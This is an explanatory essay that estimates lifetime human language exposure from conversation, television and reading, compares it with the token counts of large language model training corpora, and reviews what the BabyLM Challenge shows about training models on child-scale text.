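A typical American has heard and read roughly 300 million words by the age of 20, 700 million by 40 and 1.5 billion by 80. These totals are less certain than the counts for small children, because nobody has recorded an adult for years or logged everything a person reads. The only way to estimate them is to add up the words people hear from those around them, hear from television and other recordings, and read each year.

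### Conversation

Psychologists have measured how much adults say, but not how much they hear. Mehl, Vazire and colleagues had 396 students wear a voice recorder for several days and found that women and men both spoke about 16,000 words a day (*Are women really more talkative than men?*, 2007). Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues pooled newer recordings of 2,197 people aged 10 to 94, most of them in the United States (*Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, 2025). The participants averaged 12,792 words a day, and half spoke fewer than about 11,000.

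The recorder typically switches on for 30 seconds about every 12 minutes. Transcribers count only the wearer's words, and researchers scale up from that count. Someone who averages 8 words per recording speaks 960 words an hour, or 16,320 words over the 17 waking hours a day that the researchers assume. Americans report spending about nine hours a day in bed asleep or trying to sleep, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. That leaves 15 hours awake, which would lower the researchers' average to about 11,300 words a day.

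Figures for individuals are unreliable, because each person supplied less than three hours of audio on average. The estimate for the most talkative man was 124,134 words a day, or 122 in every waking minute, probably because he happened to be talking during an unusually large share of his recordings. The average over 2,197 people is much more reliable, though it depends on who took part. More than half of the participants were aged 18 to 24 or over 65, and both groups talk less than the people in between, who averaged about 17,000 words a day.

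To get from words spoken to words heard, it helps to think about listeners. If people only ever talked in pairs, every word would have exactly one listener, and the average person would hear as many words as the average person says. In larger groups a word has several listeners, so:

$$\text{average heard} = \text{average spoken} \times \text{average number of listeners per word}$$

Almost every spoken word is heard by at least one other person, so people on average hear at least about as many words as they speak. This doesn't hold for every individual, because a talkative person married to a quiet one can hear far fewer words than they speak.

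Nobody seems to have measured the number of listeners. Lessons, meetings and other people's conversations on the bus all push it above one. With a guess of 1.5, the yearly amount is:

$$12{,}792 \times 1.5 \times 365 \approx 7.0 \text{ million words}$$

This is close to the 6.7 million words a year that a child in an average American home hears, so 7.0 million is a reasonable estimate for every year of life.

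### Television and other recordings

The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a large sample of Americans what they did, minute by minute, on the previous day. In 2025, people aged 15 and over watched television for an average of 2.61 hours a day. This figure counts only time when watching was their main activity, so it excludes television that is on while someone cooks and podcasts played in the car.

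The number of words in an hour of television is harder to estimate. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) used subtitles to estimate that a person who watched everything on the British channel BBC1 for a year would hear 27.26 million words. The channel broadcasts for about 20 hours a day, so this is about 3,700 words an hour.

A much higher figure follows from Bohn and Short, in *Measuring Consumer Information*, who estimated that the average American took in 100,500 words a day outside work in 2008. Television supplied 45% of them, according to a summary on downes.ca (2010), and Discover's *Numbers* gives the viewing time as five hours a day. Dividing 45,000 words by five hours gives about 9,000 an hour, or 150 a minute. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, so television would have to consist of almost uninterrupted talk. A rate of 6,000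 an hour lies near the middle of the two estimates:

$$2.61 \times 6{,}000 \times 365 \approx 5.7 \text{ million words a year}$$

### Reading

Reading speed is the best-measured quantity in the calculation. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies, with 18,573 participants in total, and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. For fiction, which uses shorter words, the average is 260. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute.

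People long cited 300 words a minute as the normal reading speed, partly because of a much-reprinted table of ten readers, who appear to have been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even 238 may be slightly too high for the general population, since most of the participants in the 190 studies were students too. In one study that tested both groups, students read 248 words a minute and other local people read 218.

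How long people spend reading is much less clear. Americans read for personal interest for an average of 16 minutes a day, but that average includes the 84% who don't read for pleasure at all on a given day. The rest read for an hour and 40 minutes on average. Reading time also varies widely with education. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Time Spent Reading* gives 2018 averages of 28 minutes a day for people with a graduate or professional degree and 8 minutes for those who did not finish high school.

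Russell (2011) explains in *How Do You Define Reading?* that the Bureau regards a computer as a tool, so its interviewers ask what people were doing on it. Reading a novel on a tablet should therefore count as reading.

The bigger problem is that time diaries record most of the reading people do during other activities as time spent on those activities. *What Do Adults Read?* (1972), a survey of 5,067 American adults, found that many spent a substantial part of the day reading, often while working, shopping or travelling.

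The Bureau's averages allow a rough estimate of how long a typical reader reads each day. Besides the 16 minutes of reading for pleasure, they include 13 minutes of leisure computer use, 3 minutes of personal mail and messages, and 12 minutes of homework and research. That makes 44 minutes if people read the whole time. People also average 3.03 hours of paid work a day, counting weekends and people without jobs. If they read for a quarter of that time, it adds 45 minutes, for a total of about an hour and a half.

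The other two readers represent the low and high ends of a realistic range. One reads for half an hour a day at the slow end of Brysbaert's range of reading speeds, and nearly all of it is messages, labels and forms. The other reads for four hours a day at the fast end.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Light reader:} \quad & 30 \times 175 \times 365 \approx 1.9 \text{ million words a year}\\
\text{Typical reader:} \quad & 90 \times 238 \times 365 \approx 7.8 \text{ million words a year}\\
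\text{Heavy reader:} \quad & 240 \times 300 \times 365 \approx 26.3 \text{ million words a year}
\end{aligned}$$

### Three people at 20, 40 and 80

The three people in the table differ only in how much they read. The table counts television from age five, and reading from age ten because younger children read slowly and not very much. Each entry is the yearly amount multiplied by the number of years.

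| Millions of words | Per year | Years counted by 20, 40 and 80 | By age 20 | By age 40 | By age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard from people nearby | 7.0 | 20, 40, 80 | 140 | 280 | 560 |
| Heard from television and recordings | 5.7 | 15, 35, 75 | 86 | 200 | 428 |
| Read, light reader | 1.9 | 10, 30, 70 | 19 | 57 | 133 |
| Read, typical reader | 7.8 | 10, 30, 70 | 78 | 234 | 546 |
| Read, heavy reader | 26.3 | 10, 30, 70 | 263 | 789 | 1,841 |
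| **Total, light reader** | 14.6 | | **245** | **537** | **1,121** |
| **Total, typical reader** | 20.5 | | **304** | **714** | **1,534** |
| **Total, heavy reader** | 39.0 | | **489** | **1,269** | **2,829** |

Reading has such a large effect because people take in words so quickly when they read. A person reading at average speed takes in 14,280 words an hour, but hears fewer than 1,300 from people nearby in an average waking hour. Even so, the heavy reader has heard and read only twice as many words as the light reader by age 20, and two and a half times as many by 80.

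According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026), people over 65 watch television for 4.3 hours a day and read for pleasure for 32 minutes, while those aged 15 to 24 watch for 1.8 hours and read for 10 minutes. These differences nearly even out over adult life, so using separate figures for each age group would raise the amounts of television and pleasure reading between ages 20 and 80 by only about 4%.

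The guesses matter more. Three of them could each shift the typical reader's total at 80 by more than a tenth.

| Guess | Value used | Plausible range | Effect on the total at 80 (millions of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners per spoken word | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | −190 to +190 |
| Words in an hour of television | 6,000 | 3,700 to 9,000 | −160 to +210 |
| Share of working time spent reading | a quarter | none to a half | −280 to +280 |

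The total falls to about 0.9 billion words if all three guesses are too high and rises to 2.2 billion if all three are too low. Reading speed, viewing time, time spent reading for pleasure and the average number of words spoken a day are much better known, at least for Western countries. The data cover the years between five and fifteen poorly, because the Bureau's survey starts at 15 and the recordings of small children stop well before school age.

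The column for age 80 also describes a hypothetical person who has lived for eighty years with the habits of the 2000s to 2020s. Those habits are still changing. In an interview with Rajalakshmi (2026), *Are we talking less?*, the psychologist Matthias Mehl said that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019. The fall was steeper among people under 25. Mehl thought they might have made up for the lost words by typing, in which case some words that people would once have heard now belong in the reading column.

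### Other published totals

Frank's upper figure of 400 million words for a 20-year-old is based on a million words of speech a month and two or three books a week. Twenty years of speech come to 240 million words. Two books a week, at 100,000 words each, add about 10 million words a year, or 150 million over 15 years of reading, for a total of 390 million. At the average speed for fiction, reading two such books a week takes an hour and 50 minutes a day. The total for the heavy reader in the table is 403 million without television, but it is close to Frank's figure partly by chance, since Frank assumed more speech and less reading than the table does.

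For the lower bound, Frank's 100,000 words a month would give 24 million words by the age of 20, a little below the published 30 million. Either figure allows for almost no reading or television. Someone who watched an average amount of television from the age of five would hear over 30 million words from television alone before turning eleven, so the lower bound fits only people who grow up with little talk and few recordings.

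The Dwarkesh Podcast essay's estimate of 200 million by adulthood starts from 2,000 words an hour, heard and seen. The arithmetic holds up if a person is awake for 16 hours a day:

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million}$$

By the same age, the typical reader in the table has encountered about 260 million words. An average of 2,000 words an hour is high for a toddler but low for an adult with a desk job who watches television. Such an adult takes in about 3,700 words an hour.

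Brysbaert and colleagues estimated lifetime totals to work out how many different words a person could have come across. They imagined people who got all their language from a single source. For a person who only converses, they doubled the 16,000 words a day from the 2007 study to count both sides of the conversation. That gives 11.7 million words a year, or 234 million by age 20 and 700 million by 60. Half of those are the person's own words, which leaves 117 million and 350 million heard from others. A person who watches BBC1 around the clock would hear 545 million by 20 and 1.64 billion by 60. The typical reader in the table would reach 1.1 billion by 60.

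Brysbaert and colleagues also estimated that the average person learns 6,000 new dictionary words between the ages of 20 and 60. The typical reader encounters about 820 million running words over those 40 years, or about 137,000 for each new dictionary word learned. Adults already know most of the words they encounter, though they learn much besides vocabulary from what they hear and read.

Bohn and Short's estimate differs most. Their 100,500 words a day come to 36.7 million a year from media alone, nearly three times the 13.5 million that the typical reader in the table gets from recordings and reading combined.

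Part of the excess comes from counting an hour of watching television while browsing the web as two hours. Another part probably comes from computers. They supplied 27% of the words, according to MarketingProfs' *Americans consume 34 gigabytes of info daily*, and people used them for about two hours a day. That is 226 words a minute, which would require people to read almost the entire time they were at a computer. If Bohn and Short's estimate were right, 80 years of media alone would come to 2.9 billion words. Adding the 560 million heard from people nearby gives roughly 3.5 billion, well above the heavy reader's 2.8 billion.

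### The physical ceiling

Suppose that a person did nothing but read from the day they were born. Brysbaert and colleagues calculated this case too, with a fast reader who keeps going for 16 hours a day:

$$300 \times 60 \times 16 \times 365 \approx 105 \text{ million words a year}$$

That makes 2.1 billion words by the age of 20 and 8.4 billion by 80. Listening to speeded-up recordings wouldn't increase these totals, because comprehension declines above about 275 words a minute, according to *A Lingering Question Addressed*.

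Some people can read faster under special conditions. The Center for Educational Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* gives 800 words a minute as the fastest confirmed speed at which people still understand an English text. Readers managed it in a laboratory, where words appeared one after another at the same spot so that their eyes never had to move. A person who kept this up for every waking hour of an 80-year life would read:

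$$800 \times 60 \times 16 \times 365 \times 80 \approx 22 \text{ billion words}$$

If a token counts as a word, a frontier corpus of 30 trillion tokens is still more than 1,300 times as large.

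## Can words and tokens be counted on one scale?

In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a corpus of 30 trillion tokens contains roughly 23 trillion words. This correction is small and easy to make, but it is harder to say whether a word a child hears counts as the same amount of language as a word on a web page.

### Tokens per word

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of single characters. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds it to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Recent vocabularies hold between about 100,000 and 260,000 units. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several tokens.

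A blog post, *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), runs the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn" through a tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-4:

Chuck | Mang | ione | plays | the | fl | ug | el | horn | .

In the post's example, five words and a full stop become ten tokens. The post counts nine because its list leaves out "the". "Trumpet" is common enough to have its own token. When the same tokenizer processed an English dictionary, it kept only 6,015 words whole and split 37,012 into two tokens and 26,283 into three. Ordinary text splits far less than a dictionary because a few thousand common words make up most of it.

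OpenAI suggests counting a token as three-quarters of an English word, or 1.33 tokens per word. Measured ratios are slightly lower. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found 1.3 on web text with a recent OpenAI tokenizer, and *Beyond Fertility* (2025) found 1.22 to 1.27 across six tokenizers. Informal English gave almost the same ratio as formal English, so transcribed conversation should convert at about the same rate as newspaper text. The calculations below use 1.3 tokens per word.

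Anthropic's current tokenizer is an exception. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) found that it splits a set of English news stories into 84,000 tokens, or about two per word, while six other companies' tokenizers produce 52,000 to 54,000. Based on these counts, if Anthropic published a training total in these tokens, it would be more than 50% larger than the total for the same text using any of the other six tokenizers.

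Words in other languages usually split into more tokens. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, ran six tokenizers on the same texts in 25 languages. The last column below shows how many words 30 trillion tokens would contain if the whole corpus were in one language.

| Language | Tokens per word | Words in 30 trillion tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 24 |
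| French | 1.52 | 20 |
| German | 1.76 | 17 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 13 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 10 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 10 |

Only Greek and Maltese average more than three tokens per word, so for nearly all of these languages the conversion lowers the exposure ratio by less than a factor of three. The factor can be much larger for scripts that tokenizers handle badly. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that with GPT-5's tokenizer, Amharic takes 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English, and Bambara in the N'Ko script takes 8.9 times as many. Text in such scripts makes up too little of any frontier corpus to affect the total much.

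Mixing up the units is a bigger danger. Linguists have long used "token" to mean a running word, and some still do. *AthDGC* (2026), a collection of historical Greek texts, warns that a language model's tokenizer would give three to five times its published token count. *Right Tool, Right Job* (Wasserman and Beauchemin, 2026) mistakes the 3.3 billion words in BERT's training data for tokens and converts them into 2.5 billion words. It therefore concludes that its French model, trained on 92 million words, had 27 times fewer words than BERT, when the correct figure is 36.

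### The same amount of text in two languages

Words don't hold the same amount of information in every language either. Finnish often puts into one word what English says in three or four, and Chinese has no spaces to count words by. The usual solution is to compare translations of the same text. Depending on the tokenizer, the median language needs 1.7 to 2.2 times as many tokens as English on Serval's news stories, and Chinese needs between 5% fewer and 40% more than English.

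Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025), in *BabyBabelLM*, needed such a conversion to build child-scale training sets in 45 languages. They measured text in bytes, the units in which computers store it, and corrected for the language using a method from Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*. Each language has a byte premium:

$$\text{byte premium} = \frac{\text{bytes needed to store a text in that language}}{\text{bytes needed to store the same text in English}}$$

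Georgian has a premium of 4.34, largely because each Georgian letter takes up three bytes, while most English characters take up one. A gigabyte of Georgian therefore holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. A hundred million English words take up roughly 600 megabytes, so the same content in Georgian would take up about 2.6 gigabytes.

Jumelet and colleagues aimed for the equivalent of 100 million English words in every language and found enough text for nine. Another 15 languages have the equivalent of 10 million words, and 21 have the equivalent of one million. Where speech to children and children's books ran short, the team filled the gap mainly with film and television subtitles, so languages with equal amounts of text can still differ in the kind of text. Arnett and colleagues also checked whether corrected sizes predict a model's performance in each language better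 than uncorrected ones. They did, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

### What a word count misses

People take in most of their language as sound. Speech has no spaces between words, so infants have to work out where each word ends, while a model receives text with the words already separated, which a tokenizer then splits further. This doesn't change the number of words on either side, but it makes the child's task harder than the ratio of the two counts suggests.

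Letting a model learn how to split words makes only a modest difference. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, built models that learn this during training. Trained on 100 million words, one of them averaged 53.7% on tests of grammar and general knowledge, against 49.4% for a comparable model with a fixed tokenizer. The same design showed no gain when trained on 10 million words. These models were still given the spaces between words, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the spaces help.

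Intonation works in the opposite direction. A speaker's voice marks questions, sarcasm and the end of a sentence, and a transcript loses much of this. The typical 20-year-old from the previous section has heard 226 million words and read 78 million. If each spoken word counted as two written ones because of intonation, which is a generous assumption, the total would rise from 304 million to 530 million, and the ratio of training data to human exposure would fall by about 40%.

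A much larger human total results from counting speech the way audio models do. These models turn sound into tokens at a fixed rate, however many words it contains. At 25 tokens a second and 400 milliseconds a word, each word becomes ten audio tokens, compared with 1.3 text tokens. The young adult's 226 million spoken words then come to 2.3 billion tokens, and the ratio to a 30-trillion-token corpus drops from about 76,000 to 13,000. (Some systems use far more than 25 tokens a second, which would lower it further.)

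But this converts only the human side to audio tokens. The corpus would also come to ten audio tokens per word if someone read it aloud, which would take about 290,000 years. Audio tokens also record voices and background noise, so they are a poor measure of language. Counting everything the senses take in raises the human total further, to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by the Dwarkesh Podcast essay's estimate, though whether people need all that to learn language is a separate question.

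Everyday talk is also very repetitive. Speech to small children consists mostly of short, simple sentences about whatever is nearby, and the same words and patterns recur often. Developers, by contrast, remove duplicate pages from a corpus before training. A million words of corpus therefore probably contain more new material than a million words of talk, so the ratio understates the gap in variety. But Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that repetition can consolidate what a model has learned, while new sources broaden what it covers.

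The count should leave out code and text in languages the person doesn't know, since the person couldn't have learned from either. Code made up 16.4 trillion of the 30 trillion tokens in Microsoft's pretraining run for MAI-Thinking-1, so removing it cuts the ratio by more than half. The cut is much smaller for Llama 3, whose data was 17% code. Removing multilingual text makes little difference in Microsoft's run, because that separate category was only half a trillion tokens.

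**Rehearsal.** Both totals include repeats, such as when a model makes several passes through a corpus (up to ten in one track of the 2026 BabyLM Challenge) or a child hears the same bedtime story a hundred times. The human total leaves out the language people replay in their heads, such as a past conversation or a phone number they are trying to remember. If each replay teaches them something, it is rather like another pass through the corpus, and the human total should be larger.

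Nobody knows how often people do this, but time sets a limit. Suppose that someone silently talked to themselves at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day, from the age of three to 20:

$$150 \times 60 \times 16 \times 365 \times 17 \approx 890 \text{ million words}$$

Adding this limit to the 304 million would cut the ratio by a factor of four. The limit could be too low, because inner speech may be faster than ordinary speech and the brain may also replay the day during sleep. But it also assumes that people talk to themselves all day, which few do.

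People learn by talking as well as by listening, because others answer, misunderstand or correct them. At the adult average of 12,792 words a day, a person would say about 79 million words between the ages of three and 20, which raises the total by about a quarter. Speakers may learn a disproportionate amount from these words, since they choose what to try out. But a comparison that includes them should also include the text a model writes during reinforcement learning.

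The table applies the adjustments that can be calculated, one after another, to MAI-Thinking-1 and the typical 20-year-old.

| Adjustment, added to those above it | Model (trillions) | Person (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: one token counts as one word | 30.0 | 304 | 99,000 |
| Convert at 1.3 tokens per word | 23.1 | 304 | 76,000 |
| Leave out code | 10.5 | 304 | 34,000 |
| Add what the person says | 10.5 | 383 | 27,000 |
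| Add silent talk during every waking hour | 10.5 | 1,277 | 8,200 |

The last row is deliberately extreme, and the model still has thousands of times as much.

### Counting in bits

Information theory offers a unit that doesn't depend on where one word or token ends. The information in a word is a measure of how hard it was to predict:

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2(\text{probability of the word, given what came before})$$

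A word the reader could have predicted with certainty carries no bits. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 carries one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 32 carries five.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the information in English by having people guess a text letter by letter. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.8 bits. People guessed so well that the true figure had to be near one bit per character.

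Language models can now do the guessing. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, had a model from the Llama 3 family predict 925 short stories from the website Reddit and recorded the probability it gave to each actual token. The average was 2.56 nats, a unit worth 1.44 bits. That makes 3.7 bits per token, or at 1.3 tokens per word:

$$2.56 \times 1.44 \times 1.3 \approx 4.8 \text{ bits per word}$$

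At that rate, the typical young adult's 304 million words carry about 1.5 billion bits, or roughly 180 megabytes, about a quarter of a CD. The 30 trillion tokens carry about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or 14 terabytes. The ratio is 76,000, the same as in words, because the calculation assumes the same number of bits per word for both.

Bits change the comparison only if some kinds of language are more predictable than others, and they seem to be. Zhong and colleagues found that children's stories carry less information per token than fiction for adults, and that poetry carries more. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for a lifetime of everyday talk, but suppose that it carries 3 bits per word, while reading carries 4.8:

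$$226 \text{ million} \times 3 + 78 \text{ million} \times 4.8 \approx 1.05 \text{ billion bits}$$

The ratio would then rise from 76,000 to about 105,000. If code is more predictable than prose, which is plausible, the model's total would also shrink, offsetting some of this increase.

Compression shows why bits can be a fairer measure than bytes. Arnett and colleagues ran translated texts through a standard compression program, which removes predictable patterns. A language that had needed four times as many bytes as English then needed only about 1.7 times as many, because most of the excess had come from how computers store the letters.

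However, there is no single correct number of bits per word. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested how well models predict a text when they can see more of what came before. On web pages, the information per character fell as the context grew, and it was still falling at 10,000 characters. A word in the middle of a long document therefore carries fewer bits than the same word in a short extract.

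A deeper problem is that these estimates come from models that already know English, so they measure how much information a text gives a fluent reader. Almost every word is a surprise to a baby or to a model at the start of training, and the patterns that make text predictable to a fluent reader are what the learner has to pick up. A total in bits is a useful check on the word count, but it doesn't measure how much a learner could learn from the language.

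### The exposure ratios

Measuring in bits gives much the same ratio, so the table below uses words. It converts the model's tokens to words by dividing by 1.3, then compares the result with the number of words people have heard and read by ages five and 20. The figures for five-year-olds use Frank's low, average and high rates. Those for 20-year-olds use Frank's lower bound and the typical and heavy readers from the previous section.

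| Person | Words heard and read (millions) | $10^{12}$ tokens | $10^{13}$ tokens | $4 \times 10^{13}$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, low | 6 | 130,000 | 1.3 million | 5.1 million |
| Age 5, average | 34 | 23,000 | 230,000 | 900,000 |
| Age 5, high | 60 | 13,000 | 130,000 | 510,000 |
| Age 20, low | 30 | 26,000 | 260,000 | 1.0 million |
| Age 20, typical reader | 304 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
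| Age 20, heavy reader | 489 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 63,000 |

Frank wrote in 2023 that models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children. A trillion tokens was a large corpus then, and the $10^{12}$ column gives ratios of 13,000 to 130,000 for five-year-olds, almost exactly that range. Models trained on a trillion tokens received only about three and a half orders of magnitude more language than a typical 20-year-old.

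The largest disclosed total is now 40 trillion tokens, which adds 1.6 orders of magnitude to every row. That makes the ratio about five orders of magnitude for a typical 20-year-old and about six for an average five-year-old. The choice of person affects the ratio much more than the choice of unit does. Replacing the 20-year-old with the five-year-old multiplies the ratio by nine, while converting tokens into words lowers it by less than a quarter.

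The Dwarkesh Podcast essay's "close to a million fold" is therefore right for a 40-trillion-token corpus and an average five-year-old, but the essay makes the claim about adults. Its 200 million human "tokens" are really words, equivalent to about 260 million tokens, so the ratio for an adult is only about 150,000. A ratio of a million would take a corpus of 260 trillion tokens, six and a half times the largest disclosed total.

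## What has the BabyLM Challenge shown?

The best models trained on at most 100 million words come within three percentage points of a typical person on a test of English grammar, and do about as well as a model trained on two trillion tokens. Most of the evidence comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition held yearly since 2023. Unlike children, however, the early winners went over the same text hundreds of times, and some later entrants had help from models trained on trillions of tokens.

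### The text

The competition has two main tracks, Strict and Strict-Small. Strict has a limit of 100 million words (about 15 years of speech in an average American home), and Strict-Small has a limit of 10 million (about 18 months). The organizers supply a corpus for each track. The table shows how the larger corpus has changed.

| Source | 2023 (million words) | 2025 (million words) |
|---|---|---|
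| Transcribed conversations with children | 4 | 29 |
| Children's books and stories | 9 | 26 |
| Film and video subtitles | 42 | 20 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 | 15 |
| Conversations between adults | 9 | 9 |
| Standard Wikipedia | 10 | – |
| Other books | 9 | – |

The conversations with children come from CHILDES and include some of the children's own speech. The corpus turned out to contain racist and sexualized sentences, so the organizers cleaned it for 2026.

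In 2023, entrants in both tracks had to use the supplied text. Since 2024, they have been free to compile their own within the word limit.

### The tests

The main grammar test is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, and each set covers one point of English grammar. A pair of this kind would be:

- The girls hurt themselves.
- The girls hurt herself.

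A model gets the pair right if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second. For a model that reads from left to right, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\text{sentence}) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \times \dots$$

The two sentences are the same up to the last word, so the result depends almost entirely on which word the model assigns a higher probability after "The girls hurt". Random guessing would score 50%. In 2023 the organizers added pairs that test dialogue. For example, when one speaker asks "Can I …?", the other's answer should begin with "You", not "I".

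The challenge also tests models on tasks from GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Models trained on this little text cannot learn such a task from a prompt, so entrants first train them further on labelled examples, often thousands per task. The organizers do not count these examples towards the word limit. EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), added in 2024, tests knowledge of things such as where objects are and how they move.

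Since 2025 the organizers have also scored how closely models resemble people. People tend to read a word more slowly when they did not expect it, so one test checks whether a model gave low probabilities to the words that slowed readers down. Another compares the order in which a model learns words with the ages at which children learn them. Another uses invented words such as "veed". People disagree about whether its past tense should be "veeded", "ved" or "vode", and the test checks whether a model favours each form about as strongly as people do.

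### Hundreds of passes over the same text

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first competition drew 162 models from 31 teams. One model, ELC-BERT, won both main tracks. Its developers, Charpentier and Samuel of the University of Oslo, changed how the model's layers pass information to each other (*Not all layers are equally as important*, 2023).

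A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer receives the plain sum of what all the earlier layers produced. ELC-BERT learns how much of each to use:

$$h_{\text{in}}^{n} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \alpha_{i,n}\, h_{\text{out}}^{i}$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}^{n}$ is what layer $n$ receives, $h_{\text{out}}^{i}$ is what layer $i$ produced, and the weights $\alpha_{i,n}$ add up to one.

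This change probably isn't why ELC-BERT did so well on grammar. Charpentier and Samuel also trained LTG-BERT, the model they had started from, without the new weights, and it scored 85.8% on BLiMP, compared with 85.3% for ELC-BERT. LTG-BERT combines several earlier improvements to the standard design, and its developers had tuned it for small corpora.

Both models also trained on the same text many times. ELC-BERT went through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times and the 10-million-word corpus more than 2,000 times. Warstadt and colleagues point out that it trained on about as many samples as the original BERT, although its corpus was only about 3% as large. If we count repeats, as the human totals do, the larger ELC-BERT processed about 45 billion words, roughly 150 times what a typical 20-year-old has heard and read.

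ELC-BERT's sample efficiency therefore depends on whether repeated text is counted. After training on 10 million words, it scored 80% on BLiMP, while the best of the organizers' own models scored 75% after training on 100 million. ELC-BERT needed at most a tenth as much distinct text to reach 75%, but it partly replaced new text with extra computing. It processed about 20 billion words during training, counting repeats, while the organizers' model made 20 passes through its text and processed only 2 billion.

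The winners of a third track cut the corpus into chunks and recombined them so that each chunk appeared in 40 different contexts. This worked better than training on the same samples 40 times.

### How GPT-BERT learns

Charpentier and Samuel won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which combines two established ways of training a model (*GPT or BERT*, 2024).

A causal model, such as GPT, learns by predicting each token from only the tokens before it, as when it predicts "chased" after "The dog". A masked model, such as BERT, learns by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides, as in "The dog ___ the cat".

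The two also give their answers in different places. A causal model predicts "chased" at the position of "dog", the last word it has read, while a masked model normally predicts it at the position of the gap. Charpentier and Samuel moved the masked model's answer one place earlier, so that it also comes out at "dog". The output at position $k$ is then always a prediction of token $k+1$, whichever task the model is doing:

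$$\text{causal: } P(x_{k+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_k) \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } P(x_{k+1} \mid \text{every token not hidden})$$

With the outputs lined up, a single model can learn both tasks:

1. The developers make two copies of the corpus, one for each task.
2. In the causal copy, the model cannot look at anything to the right of the current token.
3. In the masked copy, it can look in both directions, but some tokens are hidden. The share starts at 30% and falls to 15% by the end of training.
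4. Each training step uses a mixture of passages from the two copies. The final version used one part causal to 15 parts masked.
5. The training program measures errors on both tasks in the same way and uses them to adjust the same parameters.

Even a little masked training made a difference. When it replaced one sixteenth of the causal training, the BLiMP score rose by 4.2 points in a version of the test that let the model look in both directions. (A purely causal model has had no practice at that, so some of the gain may just reflect familiarity with the format.)

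GPT-BERT also relied on repetition. It processed about 31 billion tokens in total, or more than 200 passes through its 100 million words.

### Models and people on the grammar test

The table gives BLiMP scores from the first two years. Llama 2 was there for comparison and did not compete.

| Model or people | Distinct training text | BLiMP score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' best model, 2023 | 10 million words | 63 |
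| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81 |
| Organizers' best model, 2023 | 100 million words | 75 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84 |
| People, individually | – | about 89 |
| People, answers pooled | – | 96 |

Llama 2's corpus was about 15,000 times as large as the Strict limit, yet Llama 2 scored no higher than the two winners. The exposure ratio therefore barely predicts how well these models do on BLiMP. The comparison slightly favours the winners, which could use the context on both sides of each word, while Llama 2 uses only the words that come before. BLiMP also covers only grammar, and Llama 2 can do a great deal that GPT-BERT can't, presumably with help from the extra text.

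Training GPT-BERT on ten times as much text raised its score by only five points. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found the same pattern in other models, which had learned most of what BLiMP tests from their first 10 million words.

The gap between the models and people depends on which human score we use. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that GPT-BERT scored 2.5 points below the average of 20 paid volunteers, who each judged 335 pairs. Some of the volunteers' mistakes must have been lapses of attention, because their pooled answers were right 96% of the time. GPT-BERT gets about 14% of the pairs wrong, which is slightly more than the average volunteer but more than three times the error rate of the pooled answers.

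Bazin and colleagues also object that the best scores come from models trained mainly to fill gaps. People hear a sentence one word at a time and have to produce sentences of their own, so a causal model is a better match. The best purely causal model in their comparison, a version of GPT-2, scored 75% after training on 100 million words. They conclude that no model has consistently matched people on such tests with a human amount of text. (The rarer constructions that nativists care about are harder still for these models.)

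### A limit of ten passes

In 2024, entries that used more computing tended to score higher. The organizers didn't want to reward this, since it favours well-funded teams and no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times. From 2025 they limited the number of words a model could process, counting repeats, to 1 billion in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, which allows at most ten passes over a full-sized corpus.

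The billion-word limit is still about three times what a typical 20-year-old has heard and read, but it greatly reduced how much text the previous winner, GPT-BERT, could process. When the organizers retrained GPT-BERT under the new rules as a model for entrants to beat, it processed 1.6 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many as before.

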